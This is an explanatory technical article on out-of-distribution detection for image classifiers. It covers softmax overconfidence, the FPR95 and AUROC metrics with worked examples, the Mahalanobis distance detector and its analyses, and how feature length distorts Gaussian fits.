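# Mahalanobis distance, Generalized ODIN and feature-space density methods for out-of-distribution detection

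## The detection task and how errors are counted

Out-of-distribution detection means recognising inputs of a kind absent from a classifier's training data. A classifier learns from labelled examples, such as photographs of ten kinds of object, and developers usually test it on more photographs of the same ten. In use it also receives other inputs, such as an eleventh kind of object, a page of text or the output of a faulty camera. *Generalized ODIN* (Hsu, Shen and colleagues, 2020) describes the resulting failures as often silent, because the classifier returns a class as usual and raises no error. A detector scores every input and withholds the classifier's answer when the score indicates that the input is unfamiliar. The score can be based on distances to a Gaussian distribution around each class, adjusted versions of the classifier's own probabilities, or the density of training examples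 around the input.

Inputs from the distribution that supplied the training data are in-distribution (ID), and inputs from a different distribution are out-of-distribution (OOD). Almost any two datasets differ somewhat, so this definition needs to be more precise. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found no formal definition in earlier work and proposed one in *OpenOOD v1.5*. They call a distribution OOD if nearly all of its probability lies in regions where the training distribution has almost none. For a classifier of animals, pictures of cars are OOD in this sense. If the classifier labels a badly lit picture of a cat as a dog, it has made an ordinary mistake on an ID input.

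### Why a classifier answers anyway

A neural classifier works in layers. Just before the final layer it has reduced the input $x$ to a list of numbers, the feature $z$. The final layer then computes one raw output per class, the logit $\ell_c = w_c^\top z + b_c$, where the weights $w_c$ and the constant $b_c$ come from training. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{e^{\ell_c}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}$$

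The sum in the denominator runs over the known classes only, so their probabilities add up to one, with nothing left for "none of these". The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability. In practice, a ten-class classifier rarely gives each class 10% when it receives an unfamiliar input, although in principle it could.

Part of the reason is that softmax depends on the differences between logits, not their overall level. Logits of 4, 1 and 0 give the first class a probability of about 94%, and so do logits of −6, −9 and −10, even though every class then has a low logit. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) also pointed out in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* that small differences are enough to produce a high probability, because the exponential grows so fast. When they fed random Gaussian noise to a classifier trained on MNIST's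 handwritten digits, its average top probability was 91%.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that classifiers built from ReLU units, which pass positive values through and replace negative ones with zero, can become arbitrarily confident far from their training data. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and inside each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. If an input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves, and from there the logits change at constant rates. Unless two classes have exactly the same rate, the gap between the top logit and the rest grows without limit and the top probability tends to one. This holds for almost every starting direction.

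Pixel values are bounded, so the theorem does not apply directly to images. Hein and his co-authors tested whether these bounds prevent high confidence on noise. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck, and scaled up images of random noise until the network reached 99.9% confidence; the median scaling factor was 8.1. After they projected the scaled images back into the valid pixel range, the network still gave 99.9% of them a confidence above 95%. The network was also overconfident on natural images, though less so. Its mean top probability was 0.95 on CIFAR-10 test images and 0.80 on SVHN, a dataset of colour images of street numbers, none of which belongs to any of the ten classes.

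### From a probability to a decision

A detector can still use a drop from 0.95 to 0.80. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed scoring each input by its largest softmax probability, now called the maximum softmax probability (MSP), and treating low scores as a sign that the input is OOD. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits their paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and describes MSP as a baseline that remained hard to beat.

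The detector accepts an input as familiar if its score reaches a threshold and rejects it otherwise. This rule suits scores that rise with familiarity, such as MSP. Zhang and colleagues instead score the degree of "OOD-ness", so they reverse the inequality. Multiplying a score by −1 converts it from one form to the other.

Only the order of the scores matters here. An MSP of 0.91 does not mean the input has a 91% chance of being familiar, and a detector can separate two groups even when both have high average scores. In the MNIST experiment, the noise images had a high average score, but real digits mostly scored higher, so MSP ranked a random digit above a random noise image about 90% of the time.

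### The metrics, with a worked example

A detector can err by rejecting an ID input or by accepting an OOD input. Lowering the threshold makes the first error less frequent and the second more frequent, so a fair comparison between detectors has to hold one error rate fixed or average over all thresholds.

Suppose a classifier has processed 20 ID inputs and 10 OOD inputs, with these invented MSP scores:

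| Inputs | Scores, highest first |
|---|---|
| 20 ID | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.95, 0.94, 0.93, 0.92, 0.91, 0.90, 0.88, 0.86, 0.84, 0.81, 0.78, 0.74, 0.70, 0.65, 0.60, 0.42 |
| 10 OOD | 0.89, 0.77, 0.63, 0.58, 0.55, 0.51, 0.47, 0.45, 0.38, 0.33 |

The threshold must be 0.60 to accept 95% of the ID inputs (19 of 20). The remaining ID input scores 0.42 and is rejected. Three OOD inputs score above the threshold, at 0.89, 0.77 and 0.63, and are wrongly accepted. The false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate (FPR95) is the share of OOD inputs accepted at this threshold, which here is 3 of 10, or 30%. A lower FPR95 is better.

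Several older papers instead report the true negative rate (TNR) at a 95% true positive rate (TPR), which is the share of OOD inputs that the detector catches (70% in the example). Higher is better, and subtracting the TNR from 100% gives the FPR95. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) reports a TNR of 32.47% for MSP with CIFAR-10 as ID and SVHN as OOD, which is an FPR95 of 67.53%.

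FPR95 depends heavily on the lowest-scoring ID inputs. If the detector had to accept all 20 ID inputs, the threshold would drop to 0.42 and eight of the ten OOD inputs would pass.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require choosing a threshold. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. The area under it equals the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input, with a tie counting as half. The example contains 20 × 10 = 200 such pairs. The OOD input at 0.89 has 10 ID inputs above it, the one at 0.77 has 15, and the one at 0.63 has 18. Each of the next five has 19, and the last two have all 20. In total, 178 pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 178/200 = 89%. Random guessing gives 50%.

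A detector can have a high AUROC and still have a poor FPR95. In *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) tested MSP on a CIFAR-10 network against crops from Tiny ImageNet, a set of pictures from 200 classes. AUROC was 95.3%, but FPR95 was 34.7%, meaning that more than a third of the crops were accepted as in-distribution. The two metrics can also rank the same results differently. For MSP with CIFAR-10 against SVHN, Lee and colleagues reported an AUROC of 89.88%, and Hsu and colleagues, using a different network, reported a slightly lower 88.1%. The second network's FPR95 was clearly better, at 59.5% against 67.53%.

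Neither metric depends on the proportion of OOD inputs in the stream, but the usefulness of the alarms does. If 10 of 1,000 inputs were OOD, the example's detector would catch about seven of them and also reject about 50 familiar inputs.

ID accuracy is the share of ID test inputs that the classifier assigns to the right class, and it doesn't depend on the detection threshold. Some papers describe FPR95 as the error when 95% of ID inputs are "correctly classified", by which they mean accepted as ID. If an ID image of a truck gets a high score but is labeled an airplane, the detector has correctly accepted it even though the label counts as an error in ID accuracy.

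ID accuracy matters because some detectors change the classifier and others don't. A post-hoc method computes its score from an already trained network. Liang and colleagues' method alters the image before scoring it, but they note that the network can still classify the original image, so its predictions don't change. The Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues also works on any trained softmax classifier. Other methods change the training, such as Generalized ODIN, which computes the logits differently and has to train the network in that form. This can raise or lower ID accuracy. Some training methods also use OOD examples, and Zhang and colleagues list those separately.

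### Which class is "positive"?

The meaning of "false positive" depends on which group is called positive, and the literature has not settled on a convention. Lee and colleagues and Liang and colleagues call ID inputs positive, and Hsu and colleagues also measure the true positive rate on ID data. Zhang and colleagues call OOD inputs positive, on the grounds that machine learning conventionally treats the anomaly as the positive case.

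AUROC stays the same when OOD rather than ID is treated as the positive class. Hendrycks and Gimpel showed that reversing both the labels and the sign of the score leaves the comparison within each ID-OOD pair unchanged. FPR95, however, can change. Read literally with OOD as positive, it is the share of ID inputs rejected when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. In the worked example, the detector would have to reject all ten OOD inputs, since nine is only 90%. This would raise the threshold above 0.89 and reject ten of the 20 ID inputs, giving an FPR95 of 50%, compared with 30% when ID is positive.

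Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) pointed out the mismatch in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* and used artificial detectors to show its size. One detector with an AUROC of 84.68% had an error of 46.34% counted one way and 80.14% counted the other. They also objected to setting a new threshold for every OOD dataset, since a deployed detector has only one threshold. Fixing the threshold on ID data avoids this problem because it requires no knowledge of the OOD inputs.

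Papers still define FPR95 in opposite ways. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) counts OOD inputs accepted as ID, while *What Information Matters?* (2026) describes FPR95 as the rate at which ID inputs are mistaken for OOD. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of medical imaging benchmarks, calls OOD the positive class but fixes the threshold at 95% of the ID data, as if ID were positive. Software libraries also differ, with pytorch-ood labeling OOD inputs as positive and detectors labeling ID inputs as positive. A reader comparing two FPR95 figures has to check which inputs each paper fixed at 95%. The formula in *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) makes this explicit by taking the threshold from the ID scores and counting the OOD inputs accepted.

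### What counts as unfamiliar

Hsu and colleagues distinguish two ways an input can differ from the training data. In semantic shift, the input belongs to a class that is absent from the training data. In non-semantic shift, it belongs to a known class but has a new style, such as a sketch when the training images were photographs.

Hsu and colleagues compared semantic shift (new classes) with non-semantic shift (new styles) on DomainNet, which shows the same 345 classes in several styles. Photographs of 173 classes served as ID data. MSP reached an AUROC of 75.1% on photographs of the other classes, 75.5% on sketches of the known classes, and 81.8% on sketches of the other classes, which combine both shifts. Hsu and colleagues concluded that purely semantic shift is the hardest to detect. For MSP, the AUROC on new-class photographs was only 0.4 points lower than on known-class sketches,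 but the difference was larger at the 95% setting, where 84.7% of the photographs and 79.9% of the sketches were accepted as ID.

Evaluations differ on whether a detector should reject an image of a known class when its appearance changes. The DomainNet experiment counts accepting a sketch of a known class as an error. Zhang and colleagues treat a blurry picture of a dog as ID because "dog" is still the right label, and their "full-spectrum" tests penalise a detector for rejecting it. A detector that reacts strongly to style could therefore do well in the DomainNet experiment and badly in the full-spectrum tests.

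Their benchmark, OpenOOD, supplies common datasets and code for comparing detectors; Yang, Wang and colleagues, in *OpenOOD*, presented its first version in 2022. Besides CIFAR-10 it uses CIFAR-100, which has the same number of images (50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing) spread over 100 classes, and ImageNet-1K, with about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes. For each ID dataset it sorts the OOD data into near-OOD, which resembles the training classes closely, and far-OOD, which hardly resembles them at all:

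| ID dataset | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

Sorting out-of-distribution datasets into near and far groups involves judgement. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images that overlapped with CIFAR, because a detector that correctly accepted an image of a known class would otherwise have been marked wrong. For CIFAR, they grouped the datasets by content, with objects as near and digits, textures and scenery as far. ImageNet covers too many subjects for content to give a clear dividing line, so they grouped its datasets by how well existing detectors performed. "Near" therefore means little more than "difficult for existing detectors" in the ImageNet grouping.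 Similar content does not always make detection harder either. With CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset, MSP does slightly worse on the far group than on the near one.

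## Fitting a Gaussian to each class and scoring by Mahalanobis distance

Softmax confidence can stay high far from the training data, so Lee and colleagues proposed in 2018 to score an input by how far its features lie from those of the training classes. Their detector treats each class as a Gaussian cloud of points and finds the cloud whose centre is nearest to the input's features. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which is measured relative to the cloud's spread, so a deviation counts for more in a direction where training features hardly vary.

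### From Gaussian classes to a softmax

A softmax classifier learns the class probabilities $p(c \mid z)$ directly and contains no description of what the features of a class look like. A generative classifier starts from such a description. It specifies the proportion $\beta_c$ of each class and the density $p(z \mid c)$ of its features, and Bayes' rule then gives the class probabilities:

$$p(c \mid z) = \frac{\beta_c\, p(z \mid c)}{\sum_j \beta_j\, p(z \mid j)}$$

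Gaussian discriminant analysis is the generative classifier whose class densities are Gaussian. Each density has a mean $\mu_c$, the centre of the cloud, and a covariance matrix, which records how widely the features spread in each direction. Lee and colleagues assumed a tied covariance, meaning a single matrix $\Sigma$ for all classes, so the clouds sit in different places but have the same shape. For a feature with $D$ components, the density of class $c$ is

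$$p(z \mid c) = \frac{1}{(2\pi)^{D/2}\,|\Sigma|^{1/2}} \exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_c)\right)$$

The fraction in front of the exponential is the same for every class, so it cancels in Bayes' rule. Expanding the quadratic expression in the exponent gives

$$(z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_c) = z^\top \Sigma^{-1} z \;-\; 2\mu_c^\top \Sigma^{-1} z \;+\; \mu_c^\top \Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$$

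The first term on the right doesn't involve the class, so it cancels as well. What remains is a softmax over linear functions of the feature:

$$p(c \mid z) = \frac{e^{w_c^\top z + b_c}}{\sum_j e^{w_j^\top z + b_j}}, \qquad w_c = \Sigma^{-1}\mu_c, \qquad b_c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\mu_c^\top \Sigma^{-1}\mu_c + \log \beta_c$$

This has the same form as the last layer of a neural classifier. If each class had its own covariance matrix, the quadratic terms would differ between classes and stay in the formula.

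From this result, Lee and colleagues inferred that the features of a trained softmax classifier "might also follow" Gaussian distributions with tied covariance. The derivation doesn't support that inference, because it shows only that Gaussian classes lead to a softmax. Chuang (2017), in *CS229 lecture 2 notes*, points out that class probabilities of this form do not imply Gaussian classes. CCS Machine Learning's *Gaussian Discriminant Analysis* gives a counterexample with two classes of Poisson-distributed counts with means $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$. The log ratio of their probabilities at a count $k$ is $k\log(\lambda_1/\lambda_2) - (\lambda_1 - \lambda_2)$, which is linear in $k$, so the class probabilities again take the softmax form, although neither class is Gaussian.

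The general reason follows from Bayes' rule, written as $p(z \mid c) = p(c \mid z)\,p(z)/\beta_c$. A softmax classifier determines only $p(c \mid z)$, so the overall density $p(z)$, which measures how common features like $z$ are, can be almost anything without changing the class probabilities. This does not affect classification, but OOD detection depends mainly on $p(z)$. The term $z^\top \Sigma^{-1} z$, which cancelled above, is the part of the Gaussian model that grows when a feature moves far away in any direction.

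The case for Gaussian features therefore has to come from experiments. Lee and colleagues replaced the softmax layer with a rule that assigns each feature to the class with the smallest Mahalanobis distance, and measured how accuracy changed. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of a 34-layer ResNet rose from 93.61% to 94.13%. On CIFAR-100, the accuracy of a 100-layer DenseNet fell from 77.64% to 74.01%. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 68.69% to 63.32% for an 18-layer ResNet and from 75.66% to 73.49% for a 101-layer ResNet.

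These accuracies show that the class means and shared covariance preserve most of the class information, but they are weaker evidence about the shape of each class's feature distribution. Classification depends only on which mean is nearest, whereas a detector's threshold depends on how many features of in-distribution inputs lie far from every mean. Müller and Hein (2025) checked the shape directly in *Mahalanobis++* and found that the features of many networks violate both the Gaussian and shared-covariance assumptions.

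### The estimates and the score

Fitting the model takes one pass over the training data. With $N_c$ training examples in class $c$ and $N$ in total, the estimates are

$$\hat\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} z_i, \qquad \hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c \sum_{i:\,y_i=c} (z_i - \hat\mu_c)(z_i-\hat\mu_c)^\top$$

To estimate the covariance, the method subtracts the class mean from each feature vector and pools the deviations across all classes. Pooling helps because the ResNet's features have 512 components, which gives $\hat\Sigma$ 131,328 distinct entries to estimate. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, but only 5,000 per class.

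The Mahalanobis score of an input is minus the squared distance to the nearest class mean:

$$M(x) = \max_c \; -(z-\hat\mu_c)^\top \hat\Sigma^{-1}(z-\hat\mu_c)$$

Its highest possible value is zero, which an input reaches only if its feature coincides with a class mean. Writing $d_c^2$ for the squared distance to the mean of class $c$, the logarithm of the Gaussian density is

$$\log p(z \mid c) = -\tfrac{1}{2}d_c^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\log|\hat\Sigma| - \tfrac{D}{2}\log 2\pi$$

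Because the covariance is tied, the last two terms are the same for every class and input. Ranking inputs by $M(x)$ therefore gives the same order as ranking them by their log density under the nearest class.

The density under the whole fitted model differs slightly because it adds up the contributions of all the classes. With ten equally common classes, its logarithm is at most $\log 10$, or about 2.3, below the log density of the nearest class. This gap is small in a 512-dimensional space, where squared distances typically reach several hundred.

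### An example with two classes

Suppose that features have only two components and that two equally common classes have means $(0,0)$ and $(6,0)$. Their shared covariance matrix is $\mathrm{diag}(4,\,0.25)$, so features have a standard deviation of 2 along the first axis and 0.5 along the second. The squared Mahalanobis distance divides the squared deviation along each axis by the variance there:

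$$d_c^2 = \frac{(z_1-\mu_{c,1})^2}{4} + \frac{(z_2-\mu_{c,2})^2}{0.25}$$

The points $a=(2,0)$ and $b=(0,2)$ are both at Euclidean distance 2 from the first mean. The table also includes $m=(3,0)$, which lies halfway between the means.

| Point | Squared distance to first mean | Squared distance to second mean | Softmax probability of first class |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a=(2,0)$ | 1 | 4 | 0.82 |
| $b=(0,2)$ | 16 | 25 | 0.99 |
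| $m=(3,0)$ | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0.50 |

Each probability is the logistic function of half the difference between the two squared distances. That half-difference is 1.5 for $a$, which gives $1/(1+e^{-1.5}) \approx 0.82$, and 4.5 for $b$, which gives about 0.99.

The softmax therefore gives higher confidence to $b$, the much more unusual point. In two dimensions, a fraction $e^{-r/2}$ of a Gaussian class lies beyond a squared distance $r$. About 61% of the first class lies farther out than $a$, but only about one member in 3,000 is farther out than $b$.

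The difference arises because the second component of the feature doesn't affect the class probabilities. The formulas above give softmax logits of 0 for the first class and $1.5z_1 - 4.5$ for the second. Moving $b$ from $(0,2)$ to $(0,20)$ therefore leaves its softmax confidence at 0.99 but raises its squared distance from 16 to 1,600.

At $m$ the two scores disagree in the opposite direction. The MSP of $m$ is 0.50, the lowest possible with two classes, so an MSP detector would reject it first. Its Mahalanobis distance is fairly ordinary, because about a third of each class lies farther from the class mean than $m$ does. MSP measures uncertainty between the known classes, but an input can be hard to classify without being unfamiliar.

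### The full 2018 algorithm

The detector that Lee and colleagues compared with earlier methods adds input perturbation and scores from several layers. They took the output of every residual block in the ResNet, or every dense block in the DenseNet, and averaged each channel over all positions in the image. This turns a layer's output into one number per channel. They then estimated class means and a tied covariance separately for each of these layers. For a new image $x$, the algorithm works as follows:

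1. At layer $\ell$, it finds the class $\hat c$ with the smallest Mahalanobis distance.
2. It computes the gradient of that squared distance with respect to the pixels and moves every pixel by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that should reduce the distance: $\hat x = x - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x d_{\ell,\hat c}^2(x))$.
3. It runs the altered image through the network and takes the Mahalanobis score $M_\ell$ at the same layer, searching again for the nearest class.
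4. After repeating these steps for every layer, it returns the weighted sum $\sum_\ell \alpha_\ell M_\ell$.

The method alters the image separately for each layer, so it needs an extra backward and forward pass per layer. The change is meant to raise the familiarity score, as in the earlier ODIN method, whereas adversarial attacks use similar changes to make a classifier fail.

The method perturbs familiar and unfamiliar images alike, so perturbation improves detection only if the two groups respond differently. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (Kamoi and Kobayashi, 2020) examined these responses in a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. Perturbation moved the features of SVHN images more than those of CIFAR-10 images. At first this brought the SVHN images closer to the class means, which alone would make them harder to detect, but with a larger $\varepsilon$ they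 moved past the means. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the average distance of the CIFAR-10 images was still below its starting value, while that of the SVHN images had risen far above it. With several layers combined, perturbation raised the AUROC from 98.37% to 99.14%, but it brought no improvement for some other networks and datasets.

Lee and colleagues use several layers because earlier ones may preserve details of the input that the final feature lacks. They tested the DenseNet's blocks one at a time and found that earlier blocks often separated CIFAR-10 from Tiny ImageNet and from LSUN, a set of scene photographs, better than the final feature did.

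To set the weights $\alpha_\ell$, they trained a logistic regression to tell ID from OOD images by their layer scores. A layer whose score doesn't help can receive a weight near zero. The validation set contained 1,000 ID images and 1,000 images from the OOD dataset under test, and they also used it to choose $\varepsilon$ from eleven values between 0 and 0.2. They also tested an alternative that needs no OOD images and uses adversarially altered ID images as the negative examples. In the ResNet test of CIFAR-10 against SVHN, this lowered the final TNR from 96.4% to 75.8%.

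The contribution of each part is clearest in their ablation, again with the ResNet, CIFAR-10 as ID and SVHN as OOD:

| Method | TNR at 95% TPR | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 32.47% | 89.88% |
| ODIN | 86.55% | 96.65% |
| Mahalanobis score, final feature only | 54.51% | 93.92% |
| with input perturbation | 92.26% | 98.30% |
| with several layers | 91.45% | 98.37% |
| with both | 96.42% | 99.14% |

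The plain Mahalanobis score did much better than MSP but much worse than ODIN, which also perturbs its input. Adding either input perturbation or extra layers was enough to overtake ODIN. Perturbation alone added about 38 points of TNR and the extra layers about 37, but both together added only 42, so their benefits overlap. FPR95 fell from 45.49% with the plain score to 3.58% with both additions.

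The full algorithm also had a higher TNR than ODIN in all 18 combinations of network, ID dataset and OOD dataset that Lee and colleagues tested with OOD validation images. With LSUN as the OOD dataset, the DenseNet results included both the smallest margin, one percentage point with CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset, and the largest, 50 points with CIFAR-100 (91.4% against ODIN's 41.2%).

A distance-based detector gives a high score to any image whose feature lands near a class mean, whatever the image shows. Lee and colleagues exploited this weakness by optimising images to minimise the Mahalanobis distance to a chosen class. The resulting images looked like random noise, but the classifier assigned them to the chosen class. The full detector still separated them from real CIFAR-10 images better than MSP and ODIN did, even when the attack targeted every layer the detector used. Input perturbation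 was especially useful against this attack.

### The return to a single layer

Most later work uses only the last feature layer. Müller and Hein describe this as a general shift in the field since 2018, and *MahaVar* (2026) describes even Lee and colleagues' detector as a last-layer method. A published "Mahalanobis" baseline is therefore often closer to the 54.51% row of the ablation than to the 96.42% row, even when it cites the 2018 paper.

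Dropping the other layers removes the need for OOD validation images to set their weights. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) found that the optimal weights vary with the validation set, so an ensemble may be tuned to the kind of OOD input used to calibrate it. If a detector uses only one layer, the last is a reasonable choice. *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) compared layers in zero-shot detection, which uses a pretrained model without training it on labelled examples of the task. Individual intermediate layers brought small and inconsistent gains at best, and the final layer was the most reliable. In the DenseNet result on CIFAR-10, however, earlier blocks often did better, so a layer's value seems to depend on the model and the setting.

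Some recent methods combine layers without learning their weights from OOD images. According to *MM++* (2026), X-Mahalanobis adds up the distances from different layers with weights based on variance. MM++ scales the last feature and several selected intermediate features to length one each, joins them into a single vector, and computes its Mahalanobis distance.

### Why the distance works

Kamoi and Kobayashi questioned the assumption that all classes share a covariance matrix. A logit is largely an inner product between the feature and a weight vector, so the classification depends heavily on the angle between them. Features of one class therefore tend to spread outwards from the origin in their own direction, which gives the classes different covariance matrices. When Kamoi and Kobayashi plotted the features of an MNIST classifier with only two feature components, the ellipses of the tied-covariance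 model fitted them badly. Since the detector still worked on ordinary networks, they suspected that its success came from something specific to high-dimensional features.

Their explanation uses another way of writing the distance. A covariance matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors $u_i$, also called principal components, and each eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the data along $u_i$. In these terms the squared distance to a mean $\mu$ is

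$$d^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{D} \frac{\left(u_i^\top (z-\mu)\right)^2}{\lambda_i}$$

A small deviation along a direction with very low variance can add a lot to the distance. In the two-class example, the squared deviation of $b$ was 4 and the variance was 0.25, so it contributed $4/0.25 = 16$.

If each training example's distance is measured from its own class mean, every term in the squared distance averages exactly one over the training set, because $\lambda_i$ is the average squared deviation along direction $i$. With 512 components, the average squared distance is therefore 512, and the nine directions with the most variance contribute only nine of that.

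Kamoi and Kobayashi hypothesised that the low-variance directions contribute little to classification but reveal OOD inputs. To test the first claim, they trained logistic regressions to predict the class from different subsets of the principal components of the 512-dimensional features of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 94.1% with all 512 components, 94.1% with only the first nine, and 20.5% with components 10 to 512, where guessing would give 10%. The cut after nine, which they describe as arbitrary, is a natural one for ten classes because ten class means can differ from one another in at most nine independent directions.

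They then measured how well distances restricted to the same ranges of components could separate CIFAR-10 from SVHN. Besides the distance to the nearest class mean, they tried a "marginal" Mahalanobis distance, which fits one Gaussian to all the training features and ignores the labels. The AUROCs, without input perturbation or extra layers, were:

| Distance | All components | Components 10 to 512 | Components 1 to 9 |
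|---|---|---|---|
| To the nearest class mean | 93.92% | 94.05% | 88.09% |
| To the overall mean (marginal) | 93.92% | 93.94% | not given |

Removing the nine directions with the most variance did not hurt detection performance, but using only those nine lowered it by almost six points. The Euclidean distance, which gives low-variance directions no extra weight, reached 89.33%. SVHN features also varied more than CIFAR-10 features along the low-variance directions, so dividing by the small CIFAR-10 variance magnified the difference.

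The marginal distance provides the cleanest comparison because it uses the same principal components as the classification test. With this distance, the 503 components that gave a classification accuracy of only 20.5% still gave an AUROC of 93.94%. The distance to the nearest class mean uses different components, because Kamoi and Kobayashi subtracted that mean before finding them but did not do so in the classification test. However, the experiment compares 503 directions with nine, so part of the advantage of the 503 may come from their number rather than their low variance.

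The marginal results also count against the original justification of the method. Lee and colleagues derived their score from a model of the classes, but a score without class information did equally well. In the full algorithm, the marginal version reached an AUROC of 99.10%, compared with 99.14% for the class-based version. When both had OOD validation images from the dataset under test, the marginal score was never more than 0.8 points behind in any of the 18 combinations of network and datasets.

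If the Mahalanobis distance relies on information that the softmax hardly uses, combining it with a softmax-based score should help. Kamoi and Kobayashi added ODIN's score to the logistic regression and tested the combination on OOD data not used for tuning. For the ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN for tuning and Tiny ImageNet for testing, the AUROC was 82.9% for ODIN, 89.4% for the marginal distance and 96.4% for the two combined. But for the same architecture trained on CIFAR-100, adding ODIN lowered the marginal distance's AUROC from 85.1% to 70.0%.

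The explanation doesn't extend to every network. Kamoi and Kobayashi also tested prototypical networks, which learn to classify by Euclidean distance to a representative point for each class. With handwritten characters from Omniglot as ID and from EMNIST as OOD, the marginal Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 80.34%, below the 84.71% of the Euclidean distance. For an ordinary classifier with the same architecture, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 80.65%, compared with 47.48% for the Euclidean distance.

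Larger and more recent image models also differ in which directions are useful for detection. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, used ImageNet-1K as the ID dataset and recalculated FPR95 with only the highest-variance or only the lowest-variance directions. A vision transformer pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21k collection got its best result mainly from the low-variance directions, as Kamoi and Kobayashi's account would predict. Some other models came close to their best FPR95 with few directions, while others needed most of them. A large average difference between ID and OOD inputs along many directions did not guarantee a low FPR95. One version of BEiTv2 showed stronger separation than another across much of its feature space but detected OOD inputs no better.

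## Feature length and the failure of the Gaussian fit

A network's accuracy is a poor guide to how well the Mahalanobis score will work on its features. SwinV2-B, an image transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, classifies 87.1% of ImageNet images correctly, and another transformer, ViT-B16-In21k-augreg, classifies 84.5% correctly. But when Müller and Hein tested the Mahalanobis score on both with NINCO as the OOD dataset, FPR95 was 58.2% for SwinV2-B and only 31.3% for the ViT. They traced the difference to the length of the feature vectors, $\|z\| = \sqrt{z_1^2 + \dots + z_D^2}$, which varies far more in SwinV2-B than it would if the features followed the fitted Gaussians.

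### How long a Gaussian feature should be

Suppose the features of a class follow a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. Let $\lambda_i$ be the variance along the $i$-th principal component and $\mu_i$ the mean's coordinate in that direction. The average squared length and its variance are then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|z\|^2 = \sum_i \lambda_i + \|\mu\|^2, \qquad \mathrm{Var}\,\|z\|^2 = \sum_i \left(2\lambda_i^2 + 4\mu_i^2\lambda_i\right)$$

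By Chebyshev's inequality, the squared length differs from its mean by $\epsilon$ or more with probability at most $\mathrm{Var}\,\|z\|^2/\epsilon^2$.

SwinV2-B's feature vectors have 1,024 components. If these were independent Gaussian variables with mean zero and variance one, the squared length would average 1,024 with a standard deviation of about 45. The length would be about 32, with a standard deviation of about 0.7, or roughly 2%. The spread is small because the squared length would be a sum of many independent terms, and unusually large and small ones would mostly cancel.

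The cancellation is weaker when a few directions hold most of the variance. With only ten directions of equal variance, the length would vary by more than 20%. We therefore can't tell from the formula alone how much the lengths should vary in a particular network. To measure this, Müller and Hein drew artificial features from the Gaussians they had fitted to SwinV2-B's classes. Within each class, the lengths of these features stayed close to their average.

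### What real features look like

In SwinV2-B's actual training features, average length differed strongly between classes. Lengths within a class had heavy tails, meaning that extreme values were much more common than under a Gaussian. Müller and Hein also compared four transformers with the same architecture but different training. Feature lengths varied widely in all of them except ViT-B16-In21k-augreg, which was trained with a tuned combination of data augmentation and regularisation.

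They then subtracted the class mean from every training feature and compared the quantiles along three directions with those of a normal distribution. SwinV2-B and DeiT3, another transformer, again had much heavier tails than a Gaussian, while ViT-B16-In21k-augreg stayed close to the normal curve.

To test the tied covariance, Müller and Hein measured how far each class covariance $\hat\Sigma_c$ departs from the shared $\hat\Sigma$. They first rescaled the feature space so that the shared variance is one in every direction. The difference between the two matrices becomes

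$$A_c = \hat\Sigma^{-1/2}(\hat\Sigma_c - \hat\Sigma)\hat\Sigma^{-1/2}$$

For a direction $u$ of length one, $u^\top A_c u$ is the relative error made by using the shared variance in place of the class's own. Their deviation score averages the square of this error over random directions and then over all classes. The average over directions has a closed form:

$$\mathbb{E}_u\!\left[(u^\top A_c u)^2\right] = \frac{2\,\mathrm{tr}(A_c^2) + \mathrm{tr}(A_c)^2}{D(D+2)}$$

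The score is zero if every class has the shared covariance. It was 0.26 for SwinV2-B and 0.05 for ViT-B16-In21k-augreg. The square root of the score is the typical relative difference between a class's variance and the shared variance, which was about 51% for SwinV2-B and 22% for the ViT.

### Why a short feature passes as familiar

In SwinV2-B, long features tended to be far from every class mean and short features close to one, whether the image was ID or OOD. The reason is visible when a feature $z$ is multiplied by a factor $t$:

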